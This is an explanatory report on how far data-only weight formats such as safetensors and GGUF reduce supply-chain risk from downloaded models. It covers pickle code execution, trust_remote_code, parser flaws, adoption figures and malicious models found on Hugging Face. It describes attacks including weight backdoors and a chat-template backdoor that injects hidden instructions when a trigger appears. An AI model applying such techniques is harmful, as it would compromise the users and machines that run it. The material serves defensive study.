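# How much non-executable weight formats reduce model supply chain risk

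## What a model download contains and which parts can run code

Most people who use a machine learning model download its files from a hub, a website where strangers share models they have trained, and run them on their own machines. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) reports about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Most of a download, by size, is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in arrays called tensors. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Opening a pickle file can run any code the file's maker chose. Data-only (or non-executable) formats store the same numbers without anything for the loading software to run. The best known are safetensors, which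 Hugging Face released in 2022, and GGUF, a single-file format common for models compressed to run on users' own computers.

The model supply chain is the people, websites and tools between a model's maker and its user. The risk is that someone in that chain secretly adds something harmful. How much a data-only format reduces that risk depends on what else comes with the weights and what the attacker wants.

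### The files in a model repository

A model repository is the folder on a hub that holds everything a user needs to run one model. A chat model's repository usually contains most of the following.

| Part | Usual form | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more large files, such as `.safetensors` or `.bin` | The numbers the model computes with |
| Configuration file | `config.json`, a text file | Which architecture to build and its dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary |
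| Tokenizer files | Mostly text files | How text becomes the numbered units a language model reads, and how its output becomes text again |
| Chat template | A small program in the Jinja template language, kept with the tokenizer | The exact text the model receives for a given conversation |
| Custom code (optional) | Python files, such as `modeling_*.py` | How to compute with an architecture or tokenizer that the user's software does not already know |

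Python files are the exception. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The share of downloads could be much higher, since these repositories include some prominent models. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration class. Developers have an ordinary reason to ship such files. A researcher who invents a new way of representing word order has to supply the method along with the weights. Until the standard libraries include it, a Python file is the practical way to do so, because otherwise every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

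In a GGUF download, most of these parts are in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists its contents as weights, tokenizer configuration, architecture parameters and chat template. The file therefore contains more than the weights, and a claim that is true of the weights may not be true of the chat template.

### One loading call, step by step

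The loader is the software that reads these files and builds the running model. Suppose a user loads a chat model by name with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. The order of events, mostly as the official guide Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives it, is roughly this:

1. The library downloads the configuration and the weights, or finds them in a local folder. Unless the user asks for a particular version, it takes whatever is current on the repository's main branch. Nothing from the repository has run yet.
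2. It reads the configuration file and looks up the model type. According to the reference page Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, that entry selects the matching class from the library's own code, and if the entry is missing the library falls back on the repository's name.
3. For a custom model, the configuration file points to Python files in the repository instead, through an entry that Hugging Face's *Customizing models* documents. If the user has given permission, the library imports those files. *Code can run here*, before a single weight has loaded.
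4. The library builds the architecture with random numbers where the weights will go. (Recent versions can save memory by building an empty skeleton.) The code doing the work is the library's own, or else the custom code from the previous step.
5. The library puts the stored weights in place. It uses safetensors files if the repository has them. If it has to read a pickle file, *code can run here too*.
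6. The user loads the tokenizer, which may come with custom Python files of its own, and types a message. The chat template turns the conversation into one stretch of text, the tokenizer turns the text into numbered units, and the model continues the sequence. *The template is itself a program*, and it runs again at every call.

A chat template is a program that turns a conversation into text in the form the model saw in training. A language model only continues a sequence, so to hold a conversation it needs markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. These markers differ from model to model, so each model comes with its own template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that expect different markers; with the wrong ones, both would perform drastically worse. The template takes a list of messages,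 each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. It can use conditions and loops, which developers rely on for features such as tool use.

A data-only weight format changes what can happen in step 5. Steps 3 and 6 work as before.

### Why a pickle can run code and a data-only file cannot

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and the loader carries them out in order. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text. Others fetch a function or class by name and call it with the values supplied so far. Legitimate files need this, because a saved object can belong to almost any class and rebuilding it usually means calling something. But by default the loader imports any function the file names, according to the official documentation, Python's *pickle*, which tells readers to unpickle only data they trust. A malicious pickle can be very short,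 because it doesn't have to contain the function's code. It only has to name a function already on the victim's machine and supply the argument.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows the instructions of two pickled models side by side. The ordinary file names the model's class, creates an object of that class and fills in its attributes. The altered file first fetches Python's built-in function for running text as code and calls it on a line that would erase the user's files, then continues with the instructions for the model.

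Loaders can restrict which operations they carry out. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes PyTorch's `weights_only` setting as using a restricted reader that accepts only tensors and simple types and blocks all imports during loading. The danger of a pickle therefore depends on the loader, and anyone estimating how much protection the newer formats add has to specify which pickle loader they are comparing them with.

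A safetensors file has a short header that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no function calls for the loader to restrict, and the PyTorch project's page on the format, *Safetensors*, states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. However, the file cannot hold the model's architecture, so the loader must get that from somewhere else. Formats that save the whole model include the architecture, but some of them may rebuild executable objects at load time, as *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) points out.

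Digregorio and colleagues conclude that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to the code that defines the architecture. That seems right for a custom model, because a user who avoids a stranger's pickle still runs the same stranger's Python file. The conclusion is too strong for a model whose architecture is already in the library, because the user then relies on the library's own code, which they had to trust anyway.

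### Who the attackers are and what they want

Siddiq and colleagues describe three positions an attacker can work from. They are writing about custom code, but an attacker could use the same positions to alter any file in a repository.

A malicious uploader copies a harmless model, changes it, and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. People routinely download strangers' reworked copies, which makes this easier. Fogel and colleagues note that the companies behind open models typically release full-precision weights and leave it to volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions that people run.

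An attacker who steals a maintainer's password or access token can change a popular repository directly. Signals that users rely on, such as download counts and verified badges, then make the attacker's changes look trustworthy.

The third attacker alters the files between the repository and the user, on a mirror site, in a proxy or in a cache of earlier downloads. The original on the hub is unchanged, so inspecting it won't reveal the tampering.

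Digregorio and colleagues assume that such an attacker can craft and distribute files, including by email or shared storage, but cannot change the victim's software or settings. A safe setting that the user has left on is therefore still on when loading begins, but a flaw in the loader can let a crafted file bypass it. The researchers built a model file for Keras, another machine learning framework, that switched off the framework's "safe mode" during loading and then ran code, with no user action beyond loading the file. The weight format limits what attackers in any of these positions can achieve by altering the weight file, but it does not keep them out of those positions.

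Attackers can carry out two kinds of attack. One is a code execution attack, which runs the attacker's program on the machine that loads the model. The program has the same access as the user who started the loader, so it can steal credentials or open a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that found malicious pickle files doing both. The attack targets the computer, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

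A behaviour attack changes what the model outputs without running a foreign program on the host. The attacker might retrain the model to put a backdoor in the weights, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Or the attacker might leave the weights alone and edit the tokenizer or the chat template. In Fogel and colleagues' attack, a few extra lines in the template check the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, add instructions to the model's input that the user never sees.

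A chat template can be used both to run code on the host and to change what the model reads, and the two attacks need separate treatment. In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, ran templates without a sandbox to limit what they could do, so a malicious template could run code on the host. The developers fixed this by restricting the template engine. The attack described by Fogel and colleagues works just as well on the fixed version, because it uses only ordinary template features to change what the model reads.

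A data-only weight file format such as safetensors removes the mechanism that lets a pickle run a program. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because it stores poisoned values as accurately as any others.

Attacks on a model's behaviour are not necessarily milder than attacks that run code directly. Fogel and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose altered template makes it write credential-stealing code into the applications it produces. The harmful code runs later, perhaps on somebody else's machine. If the model controls an agent with access to files and a browser, the delay may be short.

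### What trust_remote_code permits

The weight format does nothing to restrict custom code in a model download. Hugging Face's libraries run that code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. According to the *Auto Classes* documentation, the setting should be used only for repositories "you trust and in which you have read the code". Users have to check the code themselves because turning on the setting does not scan or sandbox it, and the imported files run with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

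A user who has not turned on the permission may get a yes-or-no prompt instead, with a notice that the repository contains custom code that must run for the model to load correctly and a pointer to where the code can be inspected. The default answer is no. People who load many models find this prompt a nuisance. Bevenius, a contributor to llama.cpp, the main program for running GGUF files, set the permission to "true" in one of the project's example scripts because some models need custom code and the setting avoids the prompt. That may be reasonable for developers who have chosen the model carefully, but anyone who reuses the script also allows custom code to run without being asked.

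The permission also covers whatever the repository contains at the moment of loading, so someone who read the code in March and loads the model again in June runs the June code. In its guide, Hugging Face advises users to load custom models from a specific revision, named by its commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the repository. This protects users from changes made later through a hijacked account, but not from malicious code already in the version they chose. Hugging Face also says in the guide that the hub scans every repository for malware, but still advises extra precautions with custom models. One reason for caution is that the scanning tools Siddiq and colleagues examined look mainly at saved model files and much less at the Python code around them.

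A permission also protects users only if the software enforces it. In versions of Transformers before 5.3.0, a crafted configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code without this permission, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of such flaws, describes a less serious one in which the library saved a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for consent, but did not run it until the user agreed.

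## What a data-only format guarantees by design

A data-only format is designed so that reading the weights cannot run an attacker's code. No weight format can make custom code or configuration files safe, because they sit outside the weight file.

1. The bytes of the file can only name tensors and give their types, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves.
2. The parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file, handles malformed files safely.
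3. The loader reads this file and does not fall back to a pickle copy of the same weights.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but only the one about the file's bytes is a property of the format. The other two depend on which software reads the file and how that software is configured, so they can be true on one machine and false on another.

### What the file can express

A safetensors file consists of the length of a header, the header in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and the data, in that order. The reference parser's source code, *tensor.rs*, includes a complete example that is 84 bytes long.

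| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 60 | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 9–68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | One tensor, named "test", holds 32-bit integers in two rows and two columns, and occupies the data from position 0 up to position 16 |
| 69–84 | Sixteen zero bytes | The four numbers, all of them 0 |

The safetensors parser takes the first eight bytes as a number, reads that many bytes of JSON as the header, and divides the rest of the file into tensors at the positions the header lists. Each tensor's type must come from a fixed list, and its shape and positions are whole numbers. No field can name a function for the loader to call, the way a malicious pickle does.

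The header can contain free text, both in tensor names and in an optional entry called `__metadata__`. The parser passes this text on without acting on it. A program that later ran the text as code would create a vulnerability, but the flaw would be in that program.

The data can also be any bytes, including those of a malicious program. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, mentions EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights. Malware stored this way does nothing when the model loads, because the loader treats it as numbers. Another program would have to extract and run it.

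GGUF has a similar structure but contains much more. According to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file opens with the four letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, then a description of each tensor, some padding, and the tensor data. A metadata value can be a number, a true-or-false value, text, or an array of these. As in safetensors, no value type represents a function.

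However, one of the standard text entries, `tokenizer.chat_template`, holds the chat template, which the parser only stores but the loader later runs. The premise therefore holds for a GGUF file's tensors but not for the whole file, and the claim that a GGUF file cannot run code also depends on the template engine. The template is in the file because the designers wanted a single file to contain all the information needed to load a model.

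The specification also discusses a possible extension that would store the computation graph, the sequence of operations that makes up the architecture. Software could then run models whose architecture it doesn't already know. A graph limited to tensor arithmetic would still fall far short of letting the file run arbitrary programs, but parsers would have much more to check.

### How parsers handle malformed files

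The 84-byte file is convenient for showing what the current safetensors parser checks. Each of these changes makes it reject the file:

| Change to the file | Why the parser rejects it |
|---|---|
| A header length of 200 million | The limit is 100 million bytes, which keeps a crafted header from using up the machine's memory |
| A shape of `[2,3]` | Six 4-byte numbers need 24 bytes, but the positions leave room for 16 |
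| Positions of `[4,20]` | The first tensor must begin at 0, and each later one where the previous one ended |
| One extra byte at the end | 8 + 60 + 16 = 84, but the file has 85 bytes |

The check against extra bytes exists because of an outside review. In March 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library, which two consultants did over a week. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten issues, of which three were rated medium severity, three low and none high. The other four were informational or of undetermined severity.

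The parser at that time did not compare the tensors' positions with the total size of the file, so an attacker could append anything to a valid file. The reviewers used this to build polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. Their safetensors files were also PDF documents, ZIP archives or Keras models. Two programs could open the same polyglot and load different models, one of them with a backdoor.

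A single file could also yield two different models if its JSON header repeats a name, because JSON's rules don't specify how a parser should handle duplicates. The reference parser rejected such headers, but other JSON software keeps either the first entry or the last. A scanner and a loader that use different parsers could therefore read different weights from the same file.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten issues by late April. It had to reverse its fix for the tenth, which concerned tensors of size zero, because PyTorch produces them. Some of the nine resolutions were modest. For the duplicate names, Hugging Face improved the documentation. The reviewers had recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary format in the long term, but the parser still reads JSON.

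This is fairly good evidence that the premise about parsers holds for this one. None of the ten issues let a crafted safetensors file run code through the parser, and the usual bad outcome was a crash. Part of the reason is that the library is written in Rust, which stops a program that tries to read outside the memory set aside for it. The reviewers rated the library's memory safety as strong, even though they rated its arithmetic and its handling of input data as weak. But the review was one week's work on one version of one library, and its results do not carry over to the other safetensors parsers that already existed.

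GGUF's main parser, in llama.cpp, is written in C++, which has no such automatic protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes an integer overflow in this parser. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space wraps around to a small one, like a car's odometer rolling over. The parser used values in the file to calculate how much memory it needed, and the overflow made it reserve far too little. It then copied at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever was there. With further work, attackers can sometimes use such an overwrite to take control of the program.

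OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an earlier overflow in the same function in July 2025. The developers' fix missed some places, so the 2026 flaw got around it. They fixed the newer flaw in build b8146. In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in the C++ parser and its Python counterpart. The one it rated critical was a missing upper limit on the alignment value, a number in the file that sets tensor spacing.

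Dahlgren and colleagues also found an integer overflow in safetensors that let a crafted file crash the program. A similar mistake in llama.cpp's GGUF parser let a crafted file overwrite memory. Neither format contains instructions for the loader to carry out, so the difference in severity comes from the parsers. Users who want the protection that GGUF's design offers therefore have to keep llama.cpp up to date.

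### Unread bytes at the end of a file

The two formats also differ in how their parsers handle data after the last tensor. A safetensors parser rejects a file unless its tensors fill the data section exactly. Düzgün explains that programs that run GGUF files, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read only the ranges the header points to. An attacker can therefore append a whole program to a GGUF file, and the model will load and behave as before, with no warning. Attackers have done this on Hugging Face. Like malware hidden in the weights, the appended program does not start by itself.

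The safetensors rule against unused bytes probably does not prevent all polyglot files, despite the claim in its documentation. The parser checks that every byte belongs to a tensor, but it does not check what the bytes are or whether the model needs the tensor. An attacker could add a tensor to the header and store a ZIP archive as its values. The advantage over GGUF is that the header must list the addition with a name and a size, so anyone who compares the list of tensors with the architecture can find it.

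### Which file the loader opens

A safe weight file doesn't protect users if the loader opens a different file. Transformers loads safetensors files by default when they are available, but an attacker who controls the repository can leave them out. A loader that also accepts pickle will then read the pickle file.

Many repositories hold both safetensors and pickle files, partly because of how Hugging Face's conversion tool works. According to Casey and colleagues, the tool opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore, to add a safetensors file alongside the original PyTorch model. An owner who accepts it has both files unless they delete the old one, and a script that specifies the pickle by name still loads it. The only way to be sure that a script loads a data-only file is to use a loader that rejects every other format.

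People who download a converted file are safe from code in the original pickle, but whoever converts it has to open that pickle and risks running the code. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script supplied with safetensors used PyTorch's unrestricted loading, so a malicious pickle could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The script's documentation described the new file as safe but did not warn about the original pickle. The reviewers left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step.

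### What the format adds to restricted pickle loading

Safetensors is much safer than unrestricted pickle loading, but PyTorch no longer allows unrestricted loading by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the `weights_only` restriction has been on by default since version 2.6, except for programs that supply their own pickle module.

PyTorch applies the restriction through an approved list, implemented in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. The list includes the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple containers, such as ordered dictionaries. Loading stops with an error if the file uses anything else. Users can add functions and classes they consider safe.

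The restriction also blocks some legitimate files that need more than the list allows. When PyTorch made the restriction the default, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing a whole pickled model would no longer load, and told people with such files to turn the restriction off. The error message offers the same option, with a warning to use it only for files from a trusted source. Someone who gets this error while trying a stranger's model can turn the restriction off with a small edit, and the file could then run malicious code as it loads.

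The program that calls PyTorch can also control whether the restriction applies, without the user noticing. CERT/CC reports that PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework built on PyTorch, loaded files without requiring the restriction. Safetensors has no comparable setting because the format has no executable content for a user or library to allow.

The restricted loader has had serious flaws itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a crafted file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only` turned on. The reporter noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading as safe and that people were using it to avoid the known danger of pickle. The flaw was therefore worst for people who had taken the recommended precaution. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0, which also turned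 the restriction on by default, so nobody who merely accepted the new default was exposed.

In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reported that a crafted file could corrupt memory in PyTorch's restricted loader and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, well after the restricted loader had become the default.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy shipped with version 2.6, recommends safetensors as the safest choice. It calls restricted loading "secure to our knowledge" but says it has a significantly larger attack surface, meaning that an attacker's file can reach more code. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* adds that the restriction does not guard against files designed to crash or overload the program, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

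It also gives an example of corruption after loading. A sparse tensor stores only its non-zero values and their positions. If a program builds one from positions in the file without checking them, it may read or write outside the tensor's memory. This danger seems to apply to safetensors too, because the format can store bad positions as an ordinary tensor and the parser does not check values.

Safetensors therefore still protects a user with an up-to-date PyTorch against undiscovered flaws in the restricted loader, and against people and libraries that turn the restriction off. This extra protection seems worth having, since the format has few drawbacks when the file only needs to hold weights, but it is a much smaller improvement than moving from unrestricted pickle to either safetensors or the restricted loader.

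The comparison is closer for GGUF. The 2025 overflow in its parser has a severity score of 8.9, similar to the scores of the two flaws in PyTorch's restricted loading. That similarity is weak evidence because the scores come from different versions of the rating scale. The worst of the PyTorch flaws also allowed code execution outright, while the GGUF flaws corrupted memory. Still, a GGUF file opened in an old copy of llama.cpp is not obviously safer than a pickle opened in the latest PyTorch with restricted loading on.

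### What the argument never claimed

If someone replaces the sixteen zero bytes in the 84-byte file with other values, the file still passes every check, because the parser compares sizes and positions and has no record of what the numbers should be. It also accepts infinities and the special value NaN ("not a number"), which can make a model's output useless. The checks are the same for a file with billions of weights, so a model with a backdoor can be a valid safetensors file.

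The three premises do not mention the publisher either. GGUF has standard metadata entries for a model's author, its organization and the person who quantized it (stored its weights at lower precision to save space). These entries are ordinary text, and anyone who makes a file can write a well-known company's name in them. Such a file would still satisfy all three premises, and reading its weights would still not run any code.

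This is why PyTorch's policy recommends safetensors and also advises running untrusted models in a sandbox. Under the policy, a model is untrusted if its developer is unknown or it was trained on data from unknown sources, whatever its file format.

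## How widely the guarantee applies on model hubs

A data-only format protects users only if the model they want is available in that format and needs no custom code. Researchers have counted pickle files, safetensors files and custom code on Hugging Face, but each team chose a different set of repositories, so their figures contradict one another less than they appear to.

### Pickle files in popular repositories

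*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) measured file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025. It covered only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified each format by file extension. In the last measurement, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle files and 21% contained only pickle files. (Elsewhere the paper counts 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%.) The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

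By contrast, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in only 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 newer repositories, created between July 2025 and June 2026 and each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The team started from 13 file extensions that may indicate pickle. They relied on Hugging Face's own pickle scan where it had a valid result and tested the remaining files themselves, for example by trying to load PyTorch files in an isolated container. Of 10,125 suspect files, 580 turned out not to need pickle.

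Judging by extension therefore seems to overcount pickle only slightly, too little to explain the gap between 45% and 9%. The gap probably comes mainly from the age of the repositories. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age, including many older than safetensors, while Qin and colleagues counted a single year's new ones. The two figures suggest that people who publish new models mostly avoid pickle, while many older pickle files remain in use. Some new pickle-based models are popular too. The most downloaded one that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

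The danger of a pickle-only repository also depends on whether PyTorch's restricted loading accepts its files. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and traced the function calls in 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), which together had 79.6 million downloads in a month, at least one model used something outside PyTorch's approved list, so the restricted loader would reject it. Users can load the other 85% or so with the restriction on. Flair, a text-processing library, turns the restriction off in its own loading function so that its models will load, and one of those models has had over a million downloads.

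### Shares of repositories and shares of downloads

A percentage of repositories counts an abandoned experiment the same as a model that millions of people download. The March 2025 measurement covered 16,661 repositories, less than 1% of the roughly 1.8 million models on Hugging Face at about that time, so a percentage of the whole hub mostly describes models with fewer than 1,000 downloads a month.

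Even among popular models, a format's share of repositories can differ a lot from its share of downloads. In Kellas and colleagues' data, pickle-only repositories made up nearly half of the repositories containing any pickle but had only about a fifth of the downloads (some 400 million a month out of 2.1 billion). Most of the rest, 1.7 billion a month, went to repositories with both pickle and safetensors files.

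Download counts are the better guide to how many people are exposed, but they include automated retrievals by other software, as *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. They also don't show which of a repository's files the user opened. When a repository has both formats, Transformers normally loads the safetensors copy, so the 1.7 billion downloads can't all be counted as pickle loads.

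Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They report a very low figure for safetensors use, 6.6% of the models released with weights, which would be at most about 123,000 models. Siddiq and colleagues repeat this figure as evidence that few developers have adopted safetensors.

The 6.6% figure deserves little weight. Laufer and colleagues mention it in an appendix without explaining how they counted, and they worked from each model's metadata rather than its files. The metadata has a field for the library the model uses, most often Transformers. If they counted only models with safetensors in that field, they would have missed every Transformers model whose weights are stored as safetensors. This is a guess about their method, but some undercount of this kind seems likely because pickle has become rare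 in popular new repositories.

Any percentage of the whole hub also depends on which repositories count as models. Wu and colleagues found 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026. Of the 1.94 million that were at least six months old, half held 300 MiB or more. They chose this threshold because repositories without model files are often small. Some small repositories do contain models, but an unknown number of the hub's repositories have no weights in any format, and a percentage of all repositories includes them. Among the larger repositories with at least two likes, safetensors was slightly more common in the most downloaded tenth than in the bottom 80%. The difference was negligible when they ranked models by likes.

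### Old files that remain after conversion

Casey and colleagues traced how so many repositories came to contain both formats. They started with the nearly one million repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024 and kept the 1,032 that dated from before September 2022, had changed during 2024 and contained at least one model file. They then went through the commits (saved changes) in each repository and identified formats from the files' bytes, which is more reliable than using extensions.

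Of 4,889 commits that touched model files, 418 added safetensors. Hugging Face's conversion tool produced 95.7% of these additions. Of the repositories that converted, 394 (98.7%) also kept their old PyTorch files. PyTorch's pickle-based format remained the most common in the sample in every year up to 2024.

These percentages describe old models and are probably a poor guide to new ones. The repositories predate safetensors, so their owners could adopt it only by adding a converted copy later, which is what the tool does. Someone who publishes a model today can save it as safetensors from the start and never create a pickle. Requiring repositories to have changed in 2024 may also have favoured converted ones, because accepting the tool's proposal counts as a change.

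Besides the danger of pickle, keeping the old file means that two users of the same repository can end up with different models if the owner updates one copy and forgets the other.

Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the tool's pull requests from across the hub. Owners had merged (accepted) 13.9% of them, while 83.5% were still open. Among requests made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were merged. The overall merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

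The researchers read the open requests as a sign that developers may distrust the format or the tool. That is possible, but anyone can ask the tool to convert any public repository, so many owners may never have wanted the conversion or noticed the request. Only 27 pull requests had comments from at least two people. In those, the main concern was whether the converted file worked like the original. Some developers reported files that crashed or performed worse. Developers also had reason to be careful about the tool, since researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 that an attacker could hijack it.

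### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories, a low share compared with other hubs. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller general hubs. It was 100% on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, but these hubs had only 26 and 16 repositories, respectively, and PyTorch Hub works by running Python code from the model's repository.

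The researchers counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name suggests custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or a Python file beginning with `modeling_`. A matching name does not prove that the model needs the code, so the count may be somewhat high. Text generation models made up 64.4% of the custom-code models on Hugging Face. New custom-code repositories rose from fewer than a hundred a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

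Only some of the Python files in these repositories run when a user loads the model. To find the ones that can, Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that the loader imports and used a program called JARVIS to trace the functions those files call, directly or indirectly. Of the 128,487 Python files across the five hubs, they found 67,009 that could run. The true number could be higher, because Python code can decide what to call while it is running, and the trace may miss those calls.

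They then checked the remaining files with four tools that examine code without running it. On Hugging Face, the results were as follows.

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Insecure Python habits | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Patterns of risky code | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
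| CodeQL | Flaws in how a program handles data | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | Signatures of known malware and file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | A 3D visualization file format (83%) |

Most of these findings are not evidence of an attack. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false, and Bandit rates it as a low-severity issue. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the YARA matches mainly identify file types and checks for virtual machines, and are not clear evidence of malware. The number of flagged repositories is therefore not a count of dangerous ones, and unflagged repositories may still be unsafe because a short malicious passage can look like ordinary code.

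Semgrep's second most common finding, 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code on Hugging Face, is more relevant here. A repository can therefore store its main weights as safetensors while its own Python code loads a pickle file, and a user who checked only the weight format would not notice.

The most useful figure would be the share of downloads with data-only weights and no custom code, since the full guarantee applies only to those downloads, but these studies do not report it. Siddiq and colleagues did not break down their custom-code repositories by weight format or by downloads, and the counts of pickle files do not account for custom code.

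### What developers believe about "safe" formats

Even where a safe option exists, users have to understand what it covers. Siddiq and colleagues classified just over 600 online discussions about `trust_remote_code` and the similar setting in PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought that turning on the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a specific version of the repository and believed that doing one automatically did the other. Some developers understood the danger and refused to turn the setting on, and a few of these copied and edited the model's files by hand to avoid it. Because the researchers searched for posts about these settings, their results don't show how common the misunderstandings are.

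A developer with the first misunderstanding could choose a safetensors model for safety and then unknowingly allow its custom code to run.

Casey and colleagues classified 418 discussions about safetensors in a similar way. Many developers knew that pickle was dangerous, but much of the discussion was about practical matters, such as loading files, converting them and dealing with errors. In one of the conversion tool's pull requests, a developer explained that safetensors was more about faster loading than precaution. Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that developers outside Hugging Face worry less about the threat. One comment is weak evidence for that, although people who switch for speed may well see no reason to delete the old pickle file.

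Digregorio and colleagues recruited 62 people for a survey through social media and personal contacts, without telling them it was about security. They analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each person rated how comfortable they would be running four short loading scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
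|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Keras's safe mode reassured people most, even though the same researchers had found ways to run code with it turned on. Of the 53 respondents, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with a security scanner.

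The survey is some evidence that names affect how much people trust a loading method, though the sample is small and the questions did not cover safetensors. With the protective setting off, both frameworks can run whatever code a malicious file contains, yet 83% of respondents worried about this in Keras and only 53% in PyTorch. A plausible reason is that `safe_mode=False` sounds more like a warning than `weights_only=False` does.

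## Malicious models found on hubs, and which of them the format would have stopped

Security researchers have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. An attack counts here as stopped by the format if it would have failed with the repository's weights in a data-only format and a loader that refused pickle. Everything else in the repository is assumed unchanged, including scripts, custom code and the chat template. The loader has to refuse pickle because an attacker can leave out the safetensors file.

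### Pickle attacks from 2024 to 2026

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), by the security company JFrog, describes an early case. JFrog was scanning new models on the hub several times a day when it found goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Its weight file was a pickle that opened a reverse shell as it loaded, so the victim's machine connected to an address the attacker had chosen and accepted commands from that address. The attack would have failed if the weights had been in safetensors format.

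It is less clear that goober2 was a real attack. Its payload connected to an address belonging to KREOnet, a South Korean research network. A second model had the same payload with a different address, and its page told people not to download it. JFrog concluded that the models' creators might be researchers. To find out more, JFrog let the payload connect from a honeypot, an isolated machine stocked with fake secrets. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. However, users complained about another model from the second uploader's account, and JFrog took this to mean that those users were victims. Hugging Face blocked that model.

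JFrog counted about 100 models on the hub with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a short summary of JFrog's findings, 95% of them were PyTorch models and about 20% opened a reverse shell. The remaining 5% used Keras. Nearly all of these models depended on a file type that a data-only format replaces. JFrog said that the count covered only real, harmful payloads, but it also wrote that most "malicious" payloads come from researchers and bug hunters who want to show that they can run code. It is hard to tell how to reconcile these two statements, so the count doesn't reliably show how many criminals were involved.

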